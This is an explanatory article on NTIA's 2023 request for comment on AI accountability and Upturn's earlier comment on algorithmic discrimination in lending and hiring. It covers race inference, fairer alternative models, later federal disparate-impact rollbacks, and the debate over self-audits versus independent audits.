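# Upturn and NTIA's 2023 request for comment on AI accountability

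## NTIA's request, Upturn and the record of its comments

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. On 13 April 2023 it asked the public how companies that build and use artificial intelligence should be held accountable for what their systems do. It received more than 1,400 comments, and in March 2024 it published a report with recommendations for the federal government.

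Upturn, a US nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, submitted a comment to NTIA in March 2023 as part of a proceeding on privacy and civil rights. NTIA issued its separate request for comment on AI accountability in April, with responses due in June. No Upturn comment on AI accountability from that June has been found.

### The request of April 2023

NTIA has no power to regulate AI companies. It based its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) on its role as the President's adviser and its record of policy studies, including work on how information technology affects civil rights. The report that followed, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024), written principally by Ellen P. Goodman, pointed to four bodies that do have enforcement powers: the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Equal Employment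 Opportunity Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Twelve days after NTIA's request appeared, these four issued a joint statement that existing law applies to automated systems as it does to other practices.

A request for comment is a published notice in which an agency asks the public questions. The agency opens a docket, a numbered public file to which anyone may add a comment. The comments inform the agency but do not bind it. In this case NTIA was not proposing a rule, so a comment could at most shape a report.

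NTIA asked 34 questions and set a deadline of 12 June 2023 for comments. It asked which evaluations a company should carry out before and after it releases an AI system, and what must be in place before an evaluation or certificate can support a company's claims. It also asked which other regulated fields offer useful models, whether the law should require audits or licences, and what role the federal government should play. NTIA used the term "AI assurance" for practices that give outsiders reliable evidence that a system is legal, effective and safe, but it also asked how "supposed accountability measures might mask or minimize AI risks".

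NTIA's request covered any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, a definition it borrowed from the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The definition includes chatbots and also software that screens job applicants or tenants, which falls within Upturn's area of work.

Several governments had already moved from principles to requirements, and NTIA listed examples. New York City had passed a law requiring bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. The European Union's Digital Services Act required audits of very large online platforms by auditors with no legal or financial ties to the platform. The EU's AI Act, then still a draft, would have companies show that certain high-risk systems met its requirements before putting them into use. Members of Congress had introduced bills that included audits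 or impact assessments. The United States had no general federal requirement of this kind, and NTIA's questions were largely about whether it should have one.

### Who answered

Four days after the deadline, NTIA (2023) announced that it had received roughly 1,447 written comments. Goodman later said that there were over 1,440 unique comments and that an NTIA employee had read every one. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves, around 175 from organisations or people writing in an institutional capacity, and a few from elected and other government officials.

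Industry, including trade associations, submitted about 48% of the institutional comments (roughly 84), nonprofit advocacy groups about 37% (roughly 65), and academic and other research organisations about 15% (roughly 26). Advocacy groups, the category that includes Upturn, wrote fewer than one in twenty of all the comments.

The total number of comments is a poor measure of how much the public commented on audits. By Goodman's count, about 47% of the individual commenters objected that companies were training generative AI on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit. NTIA largely left copyright to the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. Other individuals feared malicious use of AI, or doubted the credibility of the people building the systems and making the policy. The institutional comments matter most for detailed proposals on how to examine an AI system,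 and industry was the largest single group among the institutions.

### Upturn

Upturn says it "advances equity and justice in the design, governance, and use of technology". It is concerned with automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or a public benefit. Upturn and other civil rights and technology groups had pressed the Biden White House to put civil rights at the centre of its AI policy and made recommendations on discrimination in hiring, housing and financial services.

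Upturn had been studying hiring since at least December 2018, when it published *Help Wanted*, a study of hiring algorithms, equity and bias by Miranda Bogen and Aaron Rieke. Other advocates were still citing it when they wrote to NTIA in 2023.

### Self-audits, independent audits and impact assessments

Much of the argument over AI accountability is about who examines a system and what the examiner looks for. The system might be software that a company sells for ranking job applicants.

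In a self-audit, a company examines its own product. Its staff might compare how often the software recommends men and women with similar qualifications. They have access to the code, data and design records, and the company decides whether anyone outside sees the results, unless the law requires otherwise.

In an independent audit, a party outside the company examines the software against stated claims or criteria, such as the company's advertised claim that it treats older applicants fairly, or a technical standard. As Goodman recounts, NTIA distinguished in its April request between "black box" audits, which outsiders conduct without the company's help, and "white box" audits, in which the company gives them substantial access to its models and processes. A certification goes one step further, with an independent body stating that the system has met criteria set in advance.

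An impact assessment starts with the people the software may affect. Before the software goes on sale, or while employers are using it, the assessor works out which applicants it will rank, how a wrong ranking could harm them, and what they can do about it. A civil-rights impact assessment focuses on discrimination. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 230 national organisations, also recommended to NTIA the "civil rights audit", which examines how well a whole company manages civil rights concerns, not only how one system performs.

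The term "impact assessment" doesn't specify who does the assessment. Goodman counts impact assessments among the things a company does for itself, so a law that required them could still leave every company to assess itself. It therefore matters whether people calling for mandatory assessments also ask for an outside reviewer, or at least for the assessments to be published.

NTIA narrowed its use of "audit" between the request and the report. In the April 2023 request, it used the word for an examination by the company itself, a contractor or a third party. In the 2024 report, it used "audit" only for independent evaluations. It used "self-assessments" and "internal evaluations" for those that companies do themselves, which critics of the industry call self-audits.

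### Two dockets in one year

NTIA ran two proceedings in 2023 that touched on discrimination by automated systems. The earlier one concerned commercial data practices and whether they lead to disparate impacts. These are unequal and unjustified effects on a protected group, and a complainant can show them without proving intent. Koepke and Yu wrote Upturn's comment, *National Telecommunications and Information Administration Comments on Privacy, Equity, and Civil Rights*, for this earlier proceeding and put its docket number at the top.

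| | Privacy, Equity, and Civil Rights | AI Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Docket on Regulations.gov | NTIA-2023-0001 | NTIA-2023-0005 |
| Date of NTIA's request | 20 January 2023 | 13 April 2023 |
| Subject | Commercial data practices and their unequal effects on marginalised communities | Audits, assessments, certifications and other means of holding AI companies to account |
| Upturn's comment | 6 March 2023, by Koepke and Yu | None found |

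The comment files for NTIA's January and April requests are easy to confuse. Both hold comments to the same agency from the same half-year, and both deal with testing algorithms for bias. In the April request, NTIA cited the January request as an example of its work on civil rights. The docket numbers don't make the files easier to tell apart, because the April notice also carries a Commerce Department docket number, 230407-0093, and NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Received Comments* (2023) lists only that number.

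Upturn filed its comment more than five weeks before NTIA published the 34 questions in its April request, so it would be wrong to cite the comment as Upturn's response. Koepke and Yu were answering different questions, though much of what they wrote about how companies should test their models for discrimination bears on AI accountability.

The March filing does not show whether Upturn commented again in June. Some groups took part in both proceedings, including the Leadership Conference, which told NTIA that its comments on AI accountability built on those it had submitted in March. Upturn may have done the same, or it may have thought it had already made its case.

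### Whether Upturn commented in June

A web search for an Upturn comment on AI accountability finds comments from comparable organisations but none from Upturn. *Response to the NTIA's Request for Comment on AI Accountability Policy* (Oduro, Singh and Metcalf, 2023), written for the research institute Data & Society, called for mandatory public documentation, impact assessments and means of redress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023) recommended specific disclosures that the law should require of companies that develop or use AI. Both groups announced their filings on their websites within two days of the deadline. Upturn had posted its March comment on its site, so the failure to find a June comment is a reason to doubt that one exists, but a weak one, because organisations do not post everything they file.

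Another possibility is that Upturn signed a joint letter. The Leadership Conference submitted one to the AI accountability docket. Advancing Justice – AAJC's *Response to NTIA Request for Comment on AI Accountability* (2023) dates the letter to 12 June, the day of the deadline. Seven other organisations signed it: the National Urban League, the American Civil Liberties Union, the National Fair Housing Alliance, Asian Americans Advancing Justice, the National Consumer Law Center, the media justice ministry of the United Church of Christ, and the Communications Workers of America, a trade union.

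Upturn is not one of the signatories, but its work reached the AI accountability docket through their letter. They told NTIA that algorithms had reproduced patterns of discrimination in recruiting, and cited Upturn's *Help Wanted* in an endnote as evidence. Other coalitions may have sent their own letters, and Upturn could have signed one of those.

NTIA's final report does not mention Upturn in its text or its 400 footnotes. Goodman does cite the comments of Data & Society, EPIC and the Leadership Conference, the last of these on who should have a say in technical standards, not on hiring. Upturn's omission is only weak evidence that it did not file a comment. Most of the footnotes that name commenters cite them as examples of a view, and with over 1,440 comments, NTIA was bound to leave most of them out.

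NTIA's silence on Upturn's work is better evidence about influence. Goodman drew freely on material from outside the docket, including academic articles and a governance framework that three advocacy groups published in August 2023, after comments had closed. NTIA could have cited *Help Wanted*, or the March comment in its own files, whether or not Upturn commented in June, but it cited neither. Where Upturn's positions and NTIA's recommendations agree, the agreement alone doesn't show that one led to the other, since many other commenters asked for similar things.

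The docket on Regulations.gov could settle whether Upturn filed a comment in June. So could an index that NTIA placed in the docket as document NTIA-2023-0005-1452, which matches each commenter's name to a comment number. These records have not yet been checked for Upturn, so it may have filed a June comment even though none has surfaced. The March comment is the available evidence of what Upturn told NTIA in 2023.

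## What Upturn asked NTIA to do

Upturn's known requests to NTIA come from the comment of 6 March 2023 by Logan Koepke, a project director, and Harlan Yu, the executive director, as there is no June comment to draw on. NTIA could not bind companies itself, so Koepke and Yu asked it to recommend, advise and coordinate. In two of their five points, they asked it to argue for binding duties on companies.

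| Point | What NTIA should do | Would it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The federal record | Consult earlier federal reports on discrimination by automated systems | No |
| 2. Agencies | Help agencies get resources, set up joint work between them, and review civil rights laws for gaps | Not directly |
| 3. Demographic data | Call for a fresh look at bans on collecting it, argue for "affirmative obligations", and support guidance on inferring it | Yes, though the wording leaves the duty vague |
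| 4. Less discriminatory models | Argue for a duty to prevent and remedy discrimination and to search for better models | Yes |
| 5. Government testing | Advise the President that civil rights agencies need audit standards, staff and money | No |

The duties would apply to companies in areas that civil rights law traditionally covers, such as housing, employment and credit. That is narrower than the range of systems NTIA asked about in April. Koepke and Yu did not say which agency would enforce the duties or what the penalty for a breach should be.

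### The federal record and the agencies

In its January request, NTIA had asked for specific examples of harm to marginalised communities. Koepke and Yu replied that the government had been collecting them for nearly a decade. NTIA itself had helped to draft a 2014 White House report, which found that big data could lead to accidental as well as deliberate discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the White House both returned to the subject in 2016. In February 2023 President Biden signed an executive order telling agencies to protect the public from "algorithmic discrimination", apparently the first time an administration had formally defined the term.

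Agencies had also begun to apply existing laws to software. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give rejected applicants specific reasons. The Justice Department had argued in court that the Fair Housing Act applies to companies that screen tenants. The department's settlement with Meta required the company to build a system that narrows the demographic gap between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and those who see it.

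Koepke and Yu called these steps inadequate because civil rights law had not kept pace with technology and agencies lacked the expertise to test automated systems. They wanted NTIA to examine all civil rights law and suggest amendments, but did not draft any themselves.

### Asking about race

A company cannot compare how its software treats different groups unless it knows, or can estimate, who belongs to each, and lenders often may not ask. Regulation B is the federal rule that carries out the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main law against discrimination in lending. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, part of Regulation B, bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with some exceptions. Lenders must collect some of this information for many home loans, and the rule provides for collecting it on certain small-business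 loans, but lenders generally may not ask for it when someone applies for a credit card or a car loan.

The ban was meant to stop lenders from using the information against applicants, but it also deprives regulators of evidence. Koepke and Yu cited a letter from a regional Federal Reserve Bank whose examiners could not properly investigate complaints of discrimination in non-mortgage lending because they had no data. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote Regulation B at the time, considered lifting the ban in 1996 and again in 2003 but kept it both times. In 2003, the Justice Department, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and most of the federal agencies that enforce lending law wanted it lifted.

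Collecting more of this data raises an obvious privacy objection, since a company that records its customers' race can leak or misuse that information. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2023), writing to NTIA in June, wanted any accountability framework to minimise the personal information that companies collect. Koepke and Yu wanted companies to store demographic data separately and access it only for anti-discrimination work. They also asked NTIA to make sure that new privacy laws did not block testing for discrimination. Their safeguard is sensible, but they did not say who would check that companies keep the data separate.

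### The failure of voluntary self-tests

Regulation B lets a lender ask about race for a "self-test", a voluntary audit of its own compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The lender must tell applicants why it is asking and that they need not answer. The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1997) introduced a legal privilege over self-test results, after Congress amended the Act to encourage lenders to examine themselves.

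The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* sets the conditions. Neither the government nor an applicant may obtain the results or use them to prove a violation of the credit law. In return, a lender that finds a probable violation must take action to correct it. The test must also produce information that the lender could not have taken from its own records, for instance by using people who pose as borrowers.

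Koepke and Yu called this voluntary regime "ineffective" because "[v]anishingly few creditors take advantage of this exception", quoting a 2021 law journal article by Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, and two co-authors. Koepke and Yu gave no count of lenders, so their evidence is only the judgement of a well-placed official.

The text of the rule makes low use plausible. The privilege does not cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, which is the most natural way to check a credit model. A lender also loses the privilege if it publishes any part of the results, even favorable ones, or uses them to defend itself. Low use is a reason not to let companies decide whether to test, but it is little evidence of how honest or accurate their tests are. Koepke and Yu did not develop the separate objection that self-audits may be dishonest or inaccurate.

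### Inferring race from a name and an address

A lender that cannot ask about race can estimate it. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the racial make-up of people with a given surname and the places where people of each race live:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The term on the left is the probability that a person belongs to a racial group, given the person's surname and place of residence. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the tester calculates the product on the right for every group, then divides each product by their total so that the probabilities add up to one.

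In an invented case with only two groups, 60% of people with the applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 100,000 white people in the country and 6 in every 100,000 Black people. Leaving out the common factor of 100,000, the products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for Black. Dividing each by their total of 3.0 gives a 20% chance that the applicant is white and an 80% chance that they are Black, compared with 60% and 40% based on surname alone.

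The tester can split this applicant between groups instead of choosing one. In a common version of the calculation, the tester counts the applicant as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one, and adds up these fractions over thousands of applications to estimate each group's approval rate.

The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. This is not quite true, since Americans with Vietnamese and Japanese surnames tend to live in different places, though both count as Asian. BISG can also misstate the racial gap when its mistakes about race are correlated with the lender's decisions. Suppose white applicants in the invented neighbourhood are approved more often than Black applicants with the same surname. BISG attributes some of the white applicants' approvals to Black applicants, so the gap looks smaller than it is. If the white applicants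 are approved less often, the gap looks larger.

Koepke and Yu conceded much of this. They wrote that BISG appears to work better for older populations and can understate or overstate disparities, and they defended it only as a guide to the direction of a disparity across a large group. But they replied that inference is one of the few tools left where the law forbids asking about race. The CFPB was already using BISG to examine non-mortgage lending, and researchers had used such methods to measure racial disparities in tax audits. Koepke and Yu asked for joint guidance from federal agencies on which method suits which test, and for more research to make the methods accurate.

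The right method also depends on how the discrimination might arise. Airbnb, the home-rental company, wanted to know whether hosts treated guests differently because of the race they perceived. It had an outside partner's staff, rather than software, look at guests' first names and photographs and record the race they perceived. For a lender whose model doesn't use photographs of applicants, a method that estimates how applicants would describe their own race is more useful.

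### Equally accurate models with different effects

If a test finds a disparity, the lender can often defend the practice under disparate-impact law by showing that it serves a legitimate business need. The defence may fail if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need. But in a lawsuit, the person challenging the practice has to identify that alternative, which Koepke and Yu said is often infeasible. A rejected borrower, for example, is unlikely to be able to rebuild a bank's credit model. Some lenders look for alternatives themselves as part of routine compliance, but many do not.

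Koepke and Yu wanted to put the burden on companies, which would have an "affirmative obligation" to prevent and remedy discrimination in light of their own tests, and to search for less discriminatory models. This was the most demanding request in their comment, and they called it a "fundamental reorientation".

Their technical argument for it was model multiplicity, a term they took from a 2022 paper by Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas. Developers can often build several models that are equally accurate at the same task but work differently and make different predictions for particular people. This can happen even when the models share the same training data, inputs and target.

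Suppose a lender has 2,000 applicants, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B, and two models that predict who will repay. Each model is correct for 1,800 applicants.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 1,800 of 2,000 | 1,800 of 2,000 |
| Approved in group A | 600 | 550 |
| Approved in group B | 420 | 470 |
| Group B's approval rate divided by group A's | 0.70 | 0.85 |

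Both models make 200 mistakes, but not all about the same people. They also both approve 1,020 applicants. Since the number of applicants who would repay is fixed, equal accuracy and equal approvals mean that both models approve the same number of people who would default. If the loans are of similar size, the lender loses almost nothing by choosing Model 2. But a developer who stops at the first model with 90% accuracy may never find the other.

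Many companies don't look for a fairer model because they assume it must be less accurate. Koepke and Yu called this assumption misguided. They claimed that equally accurate alternatives "often" exist. That is enough to justify a duty to search, even if some searches fail.

### How close an alternative must come

Real alternatives are rarely as clear-cut as Model 2. If Model 2 were right about 1,790 applicants instead of 1,800, or cost an extra $200,000 a year to run, a company could reasonably ask whether it still had to switch.

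Koepke and Yu acknowledged that the law was unclear on this point. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, a 1989 employment case, the Supreme Court required an alternative to be "equally effective", taking cost into account. Congress responded in 1991 by restoring the law as it had stood the day before that ruling, but the earlier law had been unclear too. HUD's Fair Housing Act rules required an alternative to serve the defendant's legitimate interests, but not to be equally effective.

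Upturn asked federal agencies to specify how closely an alternative model must match the original's performance, and which costs count. It did not propose a figure. Without one, regulators can more easily enforce a duty to search for alternatives than a duty to adopt one that the search finds, because they can check whether a company compared several models but have no standard for judging its choice.

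Lenders have a more basic complaint, that the law pushes them to make decisions by race. The Mortgage Bankers Association made this complaint in federal court against a New Jersey disparate-impact rule, arguing that federal law forbids race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Koepke and Yu did not address this in 2023. Their proposal to store demographic data separately would keep race out of a model's inputs, but a lender that picked Model 2 for its ratio of 0.85 would still be considering race when choosing between models.

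### Audits by the government

Koepke and Yu asked for federal standards for "civil rights audits and assessments" of algorithmic systems that affect areas such as housing, jobs and lending. The civil rights agencies would write the standards, and government technologists or publicly funded outside technologists would carry out the audits. Koepke and Yu never used the phrase "impact assessment", and they did not ask for a rule requiring companies to hire independent auditors or publish the findings.

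Koepke and Yu wanted the government to develop tests for digital systems modelled on the undercover tests it uses to detect housing discrimination. Such tests would give it evidence that did not depend on a company's willingness to examine itself. About once a decade since the late 1970s, HUD has run national studies in which it sends out pairs of testers, matched except for race or ethnicity, and compares how landlords and agents treat them. The Justice Department has had its own fair-housing testing programme since 1991.

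An undercover tester can send a hiring tool two applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. But the tester cannot see from outside whether the developer had a less discriminatory model available, a limit that Upturn did not discuss. Finding out takes access to the developer's data and models, so government testing could support the duty to search for such models but not replace it.

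### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

When Koepke and Yu wrote, the federal government was widening its use of disparate-impact law. President Trump reversed this with Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025, which directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement.

The CFPB proposed changing Regulation B in November 2025. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, and adopted the rule as proposed. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) was published on 22 April, effective 21 July. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change, gives the old and new wording. Since 1977 Regulation B had stated that Congress intended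 an "effects test", meaning disparate impact, to apply to credit. The rule now reads: "The Act does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". A lender still breaks the rule if it deliberately uses a neutral practice as a stand-in for race or another protected trait.

This removes much of the reason lenders had under federal law to look for Model 2. The official commentary on the old rule warned that a practice with unequal effects might be illegal unless it met a business need that a less unequal practice could not reasonably meet as well. Under the new text, a lender that uses Model 1 without intending to discriminate does not violate Regulation B, even if it could easily have found Model 2.

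The CFPB argued that the regulation has to match the words of the statute. NCLC answered that courts and agencies had read those words the other way for 50 years, and that Congress had amended the Act several times without objecting. The courts have not settled the question. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026. In October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers brought a second case. NCLC, one of the organisations representing them, announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

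Other agencies have taken similar steps. HUD proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, and Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the FTC had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims by August. Neither step abolishes the legal theory. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and in 1991 Congress put the rules for proving such claims in employment cases into statute. Protection is weakest for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, where borrowers must now look to state law or persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the Act.

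The CFPB kept the restrictions on asking about race, along with the self-test exception. It revised the separate rule on small-business lending data, and lenders now have until January 2028 to comply. The data shortage that Koepke and Yu described in 2023 therefore persists for most consumer credit. The self-test privilege has also lost some of its value, because it does not apply to a lawsuit brought only under a state's fair-lending law, which is how many disparate-impact claims over consumer credit will now have to be brought.

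## How NTIA's report treats mandatory rules and independent audits

Koepke and Yu wanted companies to have binding duties to prevent discrimination and search for fairer models. NTIA's March 2024 report instead recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems, but with so many qualifications that an agency could follow the recommendation and require very little.

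### The accountability chain

Goodman describes accountability as a chain that starts with information about a system: the developer's documentation, its disclosures and the access it gives to outsiders. Evaluators use this information to test the system, for instance by auditing it or by "red-teaming", which means attacking it to find flaws. Their findings can have consequences through regulation, legal liability or the market.

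Goodman writes that "[d]isclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable", and the same is true of audits. Suppose a company that sells hiring software records what training data it used and lets an auditor run the software, and the auditor finds that it ranks women below equally qualified men. A regulator can then penalise the company, rejected applicants can sue it, and employers can buy another product. If nobody does any of these things, the audit has achieved little.

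NTIA concentrated on information and evaluation, which it called "accountability inputs". It expected liability rules to emerge largely from court cases, and proposed that the government bring together legal experts and affected communities to study liability. None of its recommendations specifies what should happen to a system that fails an audit.

### The eight recommendations

NTIA sorted its recommendations into guidance, support and regulatory requirements.

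| | What the federal government should do | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work with outside groups on guidelines for audits and auditors | Guidance |
| 2 | Improve the standard information that companies disclose about AI systems | Guidance |
| 3 | Recommend how liability rules should apply to AI, and add to them if needed | Guidance |
| 4 | Invest in staff, test data, computing power and tools that give evaluators access to systems | Support |
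| 5 | Conduct and fund research on testing AI and on tracing where content came from | Support |
| 6 | Require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk models and systems "as needed" | Regulation |
| 7 | Build capacity to handle risks that cut across sectors, possibly with national registries of high-risk uses, incidents and audits | Regulation |
| 8 | Require contractors, suppliers and grantees to adopt sound AI practices | Regulation |

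Only recommendation 6 would require companies in general to undergo outside evaluation. Recommendation 7 mostly concerns the government's capacity. Recommendation 8 covers only companies that take federal money, and it calls for good governance and risk management but does not require an independent audit.

### Voluntary or mandatory

Commenters disagreed about whether the law should force companies to have their systems evaluated. Goodman lists the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, and Data & Society among those who wanted mandatory measures. She lists the US Chamber of Commerce, the R Street Institute (a think tank that favours limited regulation) and OpenAI among those who thought voluntary commitments would be enough, though the comments themselves are harder to sort into these two groups.

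The AFL-CIO called for mandatory audits. In the passage Goodman quotes, it argued that self-certification does not protect workers and consumers, because certifications generally show only that a company followed "a promised set of guidelines", which the company or its industry has typically written.

Data & Society's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration’s Request for Comment* (2023) also called for binding rules, but its main demand was for developers to document the expected effects of their systems and submit the documents to a federal agency, not for independent audits. The agency would require consultation with the people affected, make developers address harms that a design change could reduce, and publish parts of the record. Data & Society considered audits largely technical. An audit can show whether tenant-screening software works as advertised,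 but not whether a community wants landlords to use it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NTIA AI Accountability 6 12 23* (2023) expressed "strong apprehensions regarding any mandatory third-party audit requirement", because the field still needed more research, standards and practitioners. It said that audits and assessments could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which might keep small companies out of the market. But it accepted one obligation for developers, which was to give business customers instructions detailed enough for them to use a system properly and test it for bias.

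The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wanted any law on algorithmic bias to include a defence for companies that had tested their own systems and taken steps to fix what they found. This resembles the self-test privilege in lending law, which Koepke and Yu said very few lenders used. A stronger defence might persuade more companies to test their systems, but the lending example is a reason to doubt that legal protection alone would be enough.

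In *Comments of the R Street Institute*, Thierer advised the government to "[e]ncourage, but do not force" audits and impact assessments. He argued that an algorithm is unlike an accounting ledger, where the numbers either add up or do not, because people disagree about what fairness means and how to measure it. In support, he quoted a 2022 paper that Goodman co-wrote, which said the field needed more work before audits could "reliably address algorithmic harms".

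Thierer's objection is strong against a general audit of whether a system is "trustworthy" but weaker against an audit of a specific claim. If a company advertises that its software is 90% accurate, an auditor can test that claim. Goodman also draws this distinction, noting that an audit of a company's claims is more likely to produce a yes-or-no answer and that consumer protection law already offers remedies for false claims.

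In its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), OpenAI saw a role for voluntary commitments "even before new laws are fully implemented". This treats them as a start, so OpenAI does not belong among those who thought they would be enough. OpenAI also supported licences for the most capable future models, and suggested that licence holders could be required to assess risks before release. Goodman cites this support elsewhere in the report. OpenAI was less definite about outside audits. It said they "may be increasingly valuable", but that how to choose auditors and what to judge systems against were still unsettled.

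Other businesses supported some mandatory rules. According to Goodman, the AI developer Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, wanted companies to disclose any outside assurance or explain that they had none. BSA, a software trade group, supported requiring companies to do their own impact assessments, but not requiring independent audits. Much of the disagreement was therefore about which duties to impose and on whom.

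Advocates had reason to be wary when industry supported regulation in principle. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights pointed out that industry had opposed AB 331, a California bill that would have required risk assessments before some uses of AI. The group said that civil rights protections were "too critical to leave to companies".

### What NTIA left open

NTIA wanted "a mix of internal and independent evaluations" and thought legal requirements might be needed to hold companies accountable for their choices. Its report varies in how firmly it supports those requirements. In the chapter on evaluations, Goodman says that audits are "probably appropriate for any high-risk application or model" and that NTIA recommends requiring them for designated high-risk systems where regulators have the authority. The recommendation itself is to require them "as needed". The accompanying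 text says that high-risk systems should face mandatory evaluation or certification "in some circumstances", and that requiring audits of all of them may not yet be feasible.

A company that screens tenants could not tell from NTIA's report whether it would need an audit. NTIA did not give a definitive list of high-risk systems. It called draft federal guidance that listed rights-impacting and safety-impacting systems a promising approach, but left risk to be assessed in each context. Alan Davidson, who headed NTIA, told reporters that high risk would look different in different sectors, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024). NTIA also gave no deadline. It suggested a national registry of "disclosable" audits but did not say which audits companies would have to disclose.

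NTIA said that agencies should act under "existing and/or new authorities". Some agencies can already set risk categories and require independent evaluations, while others would need new powers from Congress, but the recommendation does not list them. Commenters pointed to the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medical devices before they go on sale. Thierer disagreed with NTIA about how much authority agencies already had, arguing that any agency would need clear authorisation from Congress to mandate AI audits.

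NTIA had reason to be cautious about timing, since there were too few qualified auditors and agreed standards to audit every high-risk system in 2024. But companies have little reason to pay for audits that nobody requires, so the profession could take a long time to mature without a mandate. NTIA expected requirements to speed this up, and suggested that they might need a delayed start. With a fixed future date, auditors could expect customers and standards bodies would have time to prepare. NTIA proposed neither a date nor a test of when the profession would be ready, so an agency could put off acting indefinitely.

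The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought NTIA had gone too far. Its analyst Hodan Omaar said in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) that policy should encourage businesses to hire AI developers and engineers, not "more auditors and lawyers". She preferred voluntary frameworks because she considered them more adaptable and effective.

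Omaar is right that audits take money and skilled staff, but the burden depends on the company. An audit costing $300,000 could bankrupt a start-up but would be a small expense for a large AI developer. Another commenter, the Certification Working Group, told NTIA that audit costs were modest compared with the cost of developing a system. In a short statement, Omaar offered no evidence that voluntary frameworks reduce harm. Omaar also overstated how much regulation NTIA proposed, since five of the eight recommendations were for guidance or support.

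### Self-audits and outside auditors

A company knows its own system best. Its staff can examine the training data and design choices while there is still time to change them, and their records give an outside auditor something to check. Goodman adds that in 2024 methods for self-audits were more mature than those for independent audits. Keeping a self-audit private can also make it more candid. BSA warned that companies would search less thoroughly for problems if they had to publish their findings, and NTIA accepted that outside scrutiny could have this effect.

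A company that audits itself has an interest in a good result, so it may judge itself leniently or choose a flattering measure. A vendor might report that its hiring software is 90% accurate overall and leave out that it makes twice as many mistakes about older applicants. Data & Society considered it inevitable that developers would assess their own systems, but asked whether they alone should choose the measures. Keeping self-audits secret may encourage candour inside a company, but the public then cannot tell a rigorous audit from a weak one. NTIA concluded that self-audits were useful but unlikely to be sufficient.

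An outside auditor still has a conflict of interest if the company picks and pays the auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told NTIA that companies might avoid rigorous auditors and hire more superficial ones. Data & Society warned that even formally independent auditors could soften their findings to keep a good reputation with industry. It suggested paying for audits in other ways, such as pooling resources.

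Commenters also feared that auditors would just work through a checklist, confirming that a company had followed certain steps without looking at how its system affected people. Goodman and Julia Trehu had earlier coined the term "audit-washing" for using weak audit criteria to misrepresent a system's performance or risks. A company can do this with an outside auditor as easily as with its own staff. If the auditor tests hiring software only for differences between men and women, the vendor can advertise it as "independently audited for bias" even if it discriminates by race.

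Independent audits need rules about who may conduct them and what they must cover. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, an auditor's independence depends partly on what other services it sold to the platform in the previous 12 months. NTIA recommended that auditors disclose their methods and the standard of independence they follow. Stricter rules make audits more credible but further reduce the already small number of people allowed to do them.

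Someone also has to decide what counts as failing an audit. Auditors can use technical standards to measure a gap between groups, but Goodman notes that the bodies that write these standards hesitate to settle questions of values, such as how large a gap is acceptable. She concludes that law or regulation has to set such limits. Even people who trust auditors have a strong reason to support binding rules, because without a limit an honest auditor can only report the size of the gap.

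Some advocates thought the debate gave audits too much importance. The Center for American Progress (2023), a think tank, told NTIA that audits, assessments and certifications would not be enough alone. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that audits risk "entrenching power within the tech industry" and put most of the burden on those with the fewest resources. NTIA partly agreed, saying that audits did not reduce the need for regulators to inspect AI systems and that the government should be able to evaluate systems itself as a backstop. This is close to the government audits that Koepke and Yu had requested, though NTIA did not limit such evaluations to civil rights.

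### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021, and since 5 July 2023 it has required employers to have an independent bias audit for the automated hiring tools it covers. NTIA later recommended requiring such audits only "as needed". The law shows some of what can happen when a government requires audits before the methods are settled.

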